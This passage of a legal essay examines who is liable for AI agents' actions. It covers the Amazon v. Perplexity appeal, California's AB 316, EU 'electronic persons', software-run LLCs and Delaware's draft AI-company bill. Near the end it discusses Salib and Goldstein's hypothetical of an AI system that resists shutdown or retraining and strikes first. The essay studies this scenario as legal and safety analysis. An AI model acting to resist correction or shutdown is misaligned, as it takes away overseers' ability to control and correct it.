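"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote. It ruled only on access under the two computer-access statutes, on the evidence before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims based on such terms can succeed. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn and won an important CFAA ruling, but later lost on LinkedIn's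 user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, objects to two consequences of the decision in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A provider that does enough to help its users will at some point become the legally relevant actor, but the court did not define that point. Goldman calls the line "currently invisible" and expects inconsistent rulings and expensive litigation. He also compares the decision with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, as he understands the facts, helped disguise their requests. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers.

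Goldman also asks what the ruling means for users. If Ana is the person who accesses Amazon, Amazon might sue her. A CFAA claim against her looks difficult, because courts now read the statute narrowly and these judges were reluctant to expose users to liability. A claim for breaking Amazon's terms is easier to imagine, although it would be odd for a retailer to sue its own customers.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10, leaving the ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin,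 2026). If that evidence concerns which computers contacted Amazon, it could undermine the finding that Perplexity stayed outside.

At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon told Muse's users in a message that an unauthorized AI agent was breaking conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon publicly complained about Meta, but the agreement it cited was with its customers.

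### California's law on the autonomy defense

When a plaintiff claims that AI caused a harm, California's Assembly Bill 316 bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In California, it would rule out the theory that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

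The law does not choose between the tool view and agency law, and a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for liability. Defendants keep their other defenses and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A provider therefore can't argue that the AI acted by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Those two arguments can be hard to tell apart when the software is useful because it works out its own steps.

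The law also sets no order of responsibility among the people it covers. Ana can blame the provider for building a shopping agent that ignores limits, and the provider can blame Ana for giving it a vague instruction. The law may not apply if the shop sues Ana for an unpaid $900, because a court would have to decide whether an unpaid bill is a harm that the AI caused.

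## Proposals to give AI systems legal standing of their own

If an AI agent could be a party to a contract, Ana would not owe the shop $900. The shop's contract would be with the software, or with a company the software runs, and the shop could collect only from that party's money. Current law gives software no such standing. UNCITRAL's guide states that automated systems have no legal personality, and the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool.

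Whether legal personhood for an AI agent would help anyone but Ana depends on whether the agent has money. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who point out that an AI agent with personhood would need assets of its own that a court could seize.

These proposals do not depend on whether AI systems have feelings or deserve moral consideration. Brensing notes that corporations have legal standing without moral status, and that animals, which may have moral status, in most countries cannot make contracts or be liable for anything. Lawmakers could also grant only part of legal personhood. For example, they could allow an AI system to own property and be sued without giving it any of the rights that protect human beings.

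### Electronic persons

The European Parliament came closest to endorsing legal personhood for machines. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, it asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to eventually make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament added that this status might also apply to robots that deal independently with third parties. The resolution was not binding. Under the proposal, a robot would presumably have paid damages from the insurance or the fund that Parliament also suggested.

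More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing legal status suited them. A status modelled on a human being's might give a robot rights to dignity or pay, while one modelled on a company's would require humans behind the robot to direct it.

In October 2020, Parliament changed its position and concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems be liable even without fault and be required to carry insurance. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood.

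AI agents that exist only as software are also harder to tell apart than robots, which have separate bodies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with a scenario set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent improve her slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on another company's model, and a group of cheaper agents tests her router and looks at access points nearby. If any of this software damages a neighbor's network, it is unclear which software the neighbor should sue. The article proposes a company, owned by humans and run by AI, that holds property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name.

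### Companies without people

American company law may already allow something similar. In a series of articles beginning in 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a limited liability company (LLC) could operate entirely under the control of software. An LLC is a common business form whose owners, called members, do not normally owe its debts. Under Bayern's technique, someone forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement (the company's internal rules) that requires the company to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. The company is a legal person even though the program is not, and nobody remains to overrule the program. The signatories of the European letter had assumed that a company needs humans behind it, but if Bayern is right, an American LLC may not.

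The proposal's weak point is the withdrawal of the company's last member. Under the uniform model statute for LLCs, a company dissolves after ninety days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override. But a court might decide that legislators meant only to cover a gap between owners, such as the months after a sole owner's death, and not to let a company exist indefinitely without an owner.

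Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and conduct illegal business, and called for reforms to keep them from being formed. Brensing thinks that rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly met this concern. Those rules are now much weaker in the United States, because the Treasury exempted American companies from the federal rule in March 2025.

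In 2023, *Science* published "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai. According to Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, its argument is that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge (*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, 2026). The lack of a clear prohibition does not show that the law permits this, and a business relying on the argument would be taking a risk. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want a statute that settles the matter.

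### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

AI agents can already manage businesses that belong to ordinary companies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. Delaware's proposal would make an AI agent the legal manager of a company. It could have effects well beyond the state, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there.

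The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated June 2, 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC has exactly one member, who chooses an AI agent to manage it. If the company has no manager, the member must run it and find a new AI agent within 30 days. If it has no member, it dissolves. The operating agreement cannot change that, so Bayern's technique would not work with an AIC.

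The draft provides that "The manager is an agent of the AIC." If Delaware enacted it, the answer to the AI100 panel's question would be yes for at least one kind of company. The draft also counts an AI agent as a "person" when that word refers to the manager. However, it does not let the AI agent own anything, since the property belongs to the company and the profits go to the member.

An AIC can sue and be sued in its own name, and can do whatever is necessary or convenient for the purpose stated in its public filing. The purpose can be any lawful business except banking. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name. The AI agent could therefore sign a contract but would need the member's agreement to enforce it in court.

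The drafters also addressed a program's state of mind, which the Singapore judges in *Quoine* determined by looking at what the programmer knew. A Delaware court would presume that an AIC knows every fact its AI agent possesses or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. An AIC that received an order with a stated limit of $500 and an acceptance at $900 could hardly deny knowing about the limit. But the knowledge presumption is extremely broad, because a large language model can derive a vast number of facts that have no bearing on the deal.

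In return for limited liability, the member must put cash into the company at the start and keep the company "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the company's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The member and the AI agent must each keep a signed record of every action they take.

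The company is then responsible for its own debts. As long as the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted, nobody can hold the member liable solely because the company was the member's instrument (the tool view) or solely under agency law (the tool view's main rival). The member loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. "Willful" has an unusually wide meaning here, because it includes cases where the violator merely should have known that the law prohibited the conduct.

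At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members decides which applicants to admit. Its members are the Secretary of State, who chairs it, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the head of the state's AI commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists chosen by the Governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. Applicants can ask for exemptions from Delaware statutes, regulations and licensing requirements, but the agency in charge of a rule can refuse to waive it, and criminal and consumer protection law always apply. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the program closes after 30 months.

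Applicants cannot appeal the committee's decisions. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears disputes over an AIC's transactions, and the state's Supreme Court reviews that court's decisions, so the Chief Justice might vote to admit a company and later hear a case about it. Officials who sit on the committee by virtue of their office can send someone else, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

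Consumers could not take part in the trial. Only an organization could apply, and an AIC could test its service only on other organizations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose its owner, the owner's liability shield, the test's end date and the fact that Delaware does not endorse the service. An organization that then deals with the AIC would accept the Court of Chancery as the only place to bring a dispute.

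That business would have trouble finding out how the AIC had treated others. Under the draft, Delaware's public records law would not cover records that applicants and participants submit to the state. Officials may share those records with other regulators, and the committee must publish a final report, but a supplier probably could not obtain earlier complaints about the company before dealing with it.

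### A debt the company cannot pay

Suppose Ana forms an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the LLC becomes the member of an AIC that buys phones and resells them to businesses. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $50,000, and the LLC puts in $60,000 in cash. The AI manager orders 200 phones from a wholesaler at $900 each, so the AIC owes $180,000, due in 30 days. If the phones are worth what they cost, the AIC has assets of $240,000. It needs more than $230,000, its debt plus the minimum, so it passes the main test of adequate capital.

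Then a newer phone comes out, and the AIC has to sell its phones for only $100,000. It now has $160,000 and owes $180,000. The wholesaler cannot demand the missing $20,000 from the LLC merely because the LLC owns the AIC. However, the LLC has a duty to top up the AIC's capital, and the draft allows creditors to enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. The AIC again needs more than $230,000, so the LLC has to pay in just over $70,000. The wholesaler gets its full $180,000, and about $50,000 stays in the AIC.

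Read literally, the duty to top up therefore cancels much of the limited liability. The member bears the full $80,000 drop in the phones' value, even though it initially invested only $60,000. A court might read the duty more narrowly, since the drafters evidently wanted to protect members.

The wholesaler may not be paid in full because the member is itself an LLC. If Ana's LLC put all its money into the AIC, it cannot pay the $70,000, and Ana doesn't normally owe the LLC's debts. The wholesaler then receives at most $160,000 of the $180,000 it is owed. Because only organizations can enter the trial, many AICs would have a second layer of limited liability. An applicant has to prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but only the AIC has a continuing duty to stay adequately capitalized. If Ana had used the AI agent in her own name, she would have owed the wholesaler the full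 amount.

### Who benefits from the shield

Critics disagree about whether the draft protects owners too little or too much. The law professor Ann Lipton doubts that an AIC would provide the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. The duty to top up capital supports her doubt. So does the fact that the draft protects the member only from liability for being the member, so a victim could still sue a member that carelessly chose an unsuitable AI agent. But Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield looked excessively generous and lacked a developed justification, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports. Both may be right, because the draft burdens a member that has money, but owners can avoid much of that burden by keeping their money elsewhere.

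The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the shield is "like any limited liability company". In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank sees important differences between AI companies and ordinary ones. AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with very little capital. A business with $500,000 can pay for $400,000 of harm. If the owner had divided the money equally among ten companies, and one of them caused the harm, the victims might be able to recover only $50,000.

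Zucca also worries that many of these companies would run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Pooling risk, as insurers do, works badly when many claims arise at the same time. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect, but under current law it bears only a small part of the cost. Capital rules may not help either. Insurers in Europe must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and Zucca argues that a standard like this gives almost no reward for preventing rare failures that many companies share. He proposes adding up liability across companies under common control, making developers pay for harm from defects in their models, and requiring them to hold capital for that purpose.

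The Delaware draft does neither. During the trial, the committee could refuse an applicant who wanted to create ten thinly funded companies. But Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move AICs out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the trial succeeds, and the committee's check might then disappear.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States offers no such form, they expect AI businesses to move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. A registered company with a name, an address and a required amount of cash is easier to sue than an anonymous program. For ordinary contracts, however, the person using the software is already a target. An AIC would replace that person with a company whose money may run out. It is also unclear why someone who wanted to be untraceable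 would apply to a committee chaired by the Secretary of State. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register of AI agents, which could make the responsible people easier to find without limiting what they owe.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* draws attention to who is making the case. Norm Ai, Nay's company, sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership that is developing the AIC framework. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the trial, told a state meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Both disclosed their positions in the article. Their interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to want evidence from people with nothing to gain.

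On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

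### Rights for the AI itself

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein go further. They would give sufficiently advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs, because they think this would make humans safer. They imagine an AI system whose goals conflict with ours. Humans can switch it off or retrain it, and it can try to stop them. Each side then does best by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither struck. Enforceable contracts could change this by letting the two sides trade repeatedly. If the expected gains from future trade are large enough, each side would lose more by attacking than it would gain.

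The argument works only if the AI system wants something and can keep what it earns. The software managing an AIC earns nothing, so the threat of losing money would deter only the AIC's owner. *How to Count AIs* predicts that its AI-run companies "will respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability". This holds only if the AI in charge cares about the company's money, which company law cannot ensure. Property rights are also dangerous because an AI system with hostile goals could use its earnings to pursue them.

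In a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), Wulf Kaal considers reputation instead of money as an incentive for AI agents. An agent with a good record has something to lose by misbehaving, and may accept a temporary pause if it expects to keep the record and resume work afterwards. The incentive weakens if the pause might be indefinite or if someone might wrongly destroy the record.

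Some American states have moved in the other direction. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, along with animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. Neither law would clearly stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in those states, because the legal person would be the company, not the software that manages it. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, addresses such arrangements more directly. It would deny AI systems personhood and the ability to own property, and prohibit them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. If Ohio enacted that rule and Delaware enacted the AIC, an Ohio court might have to decide whether a contract signed by an AIC's manager bound anyone.
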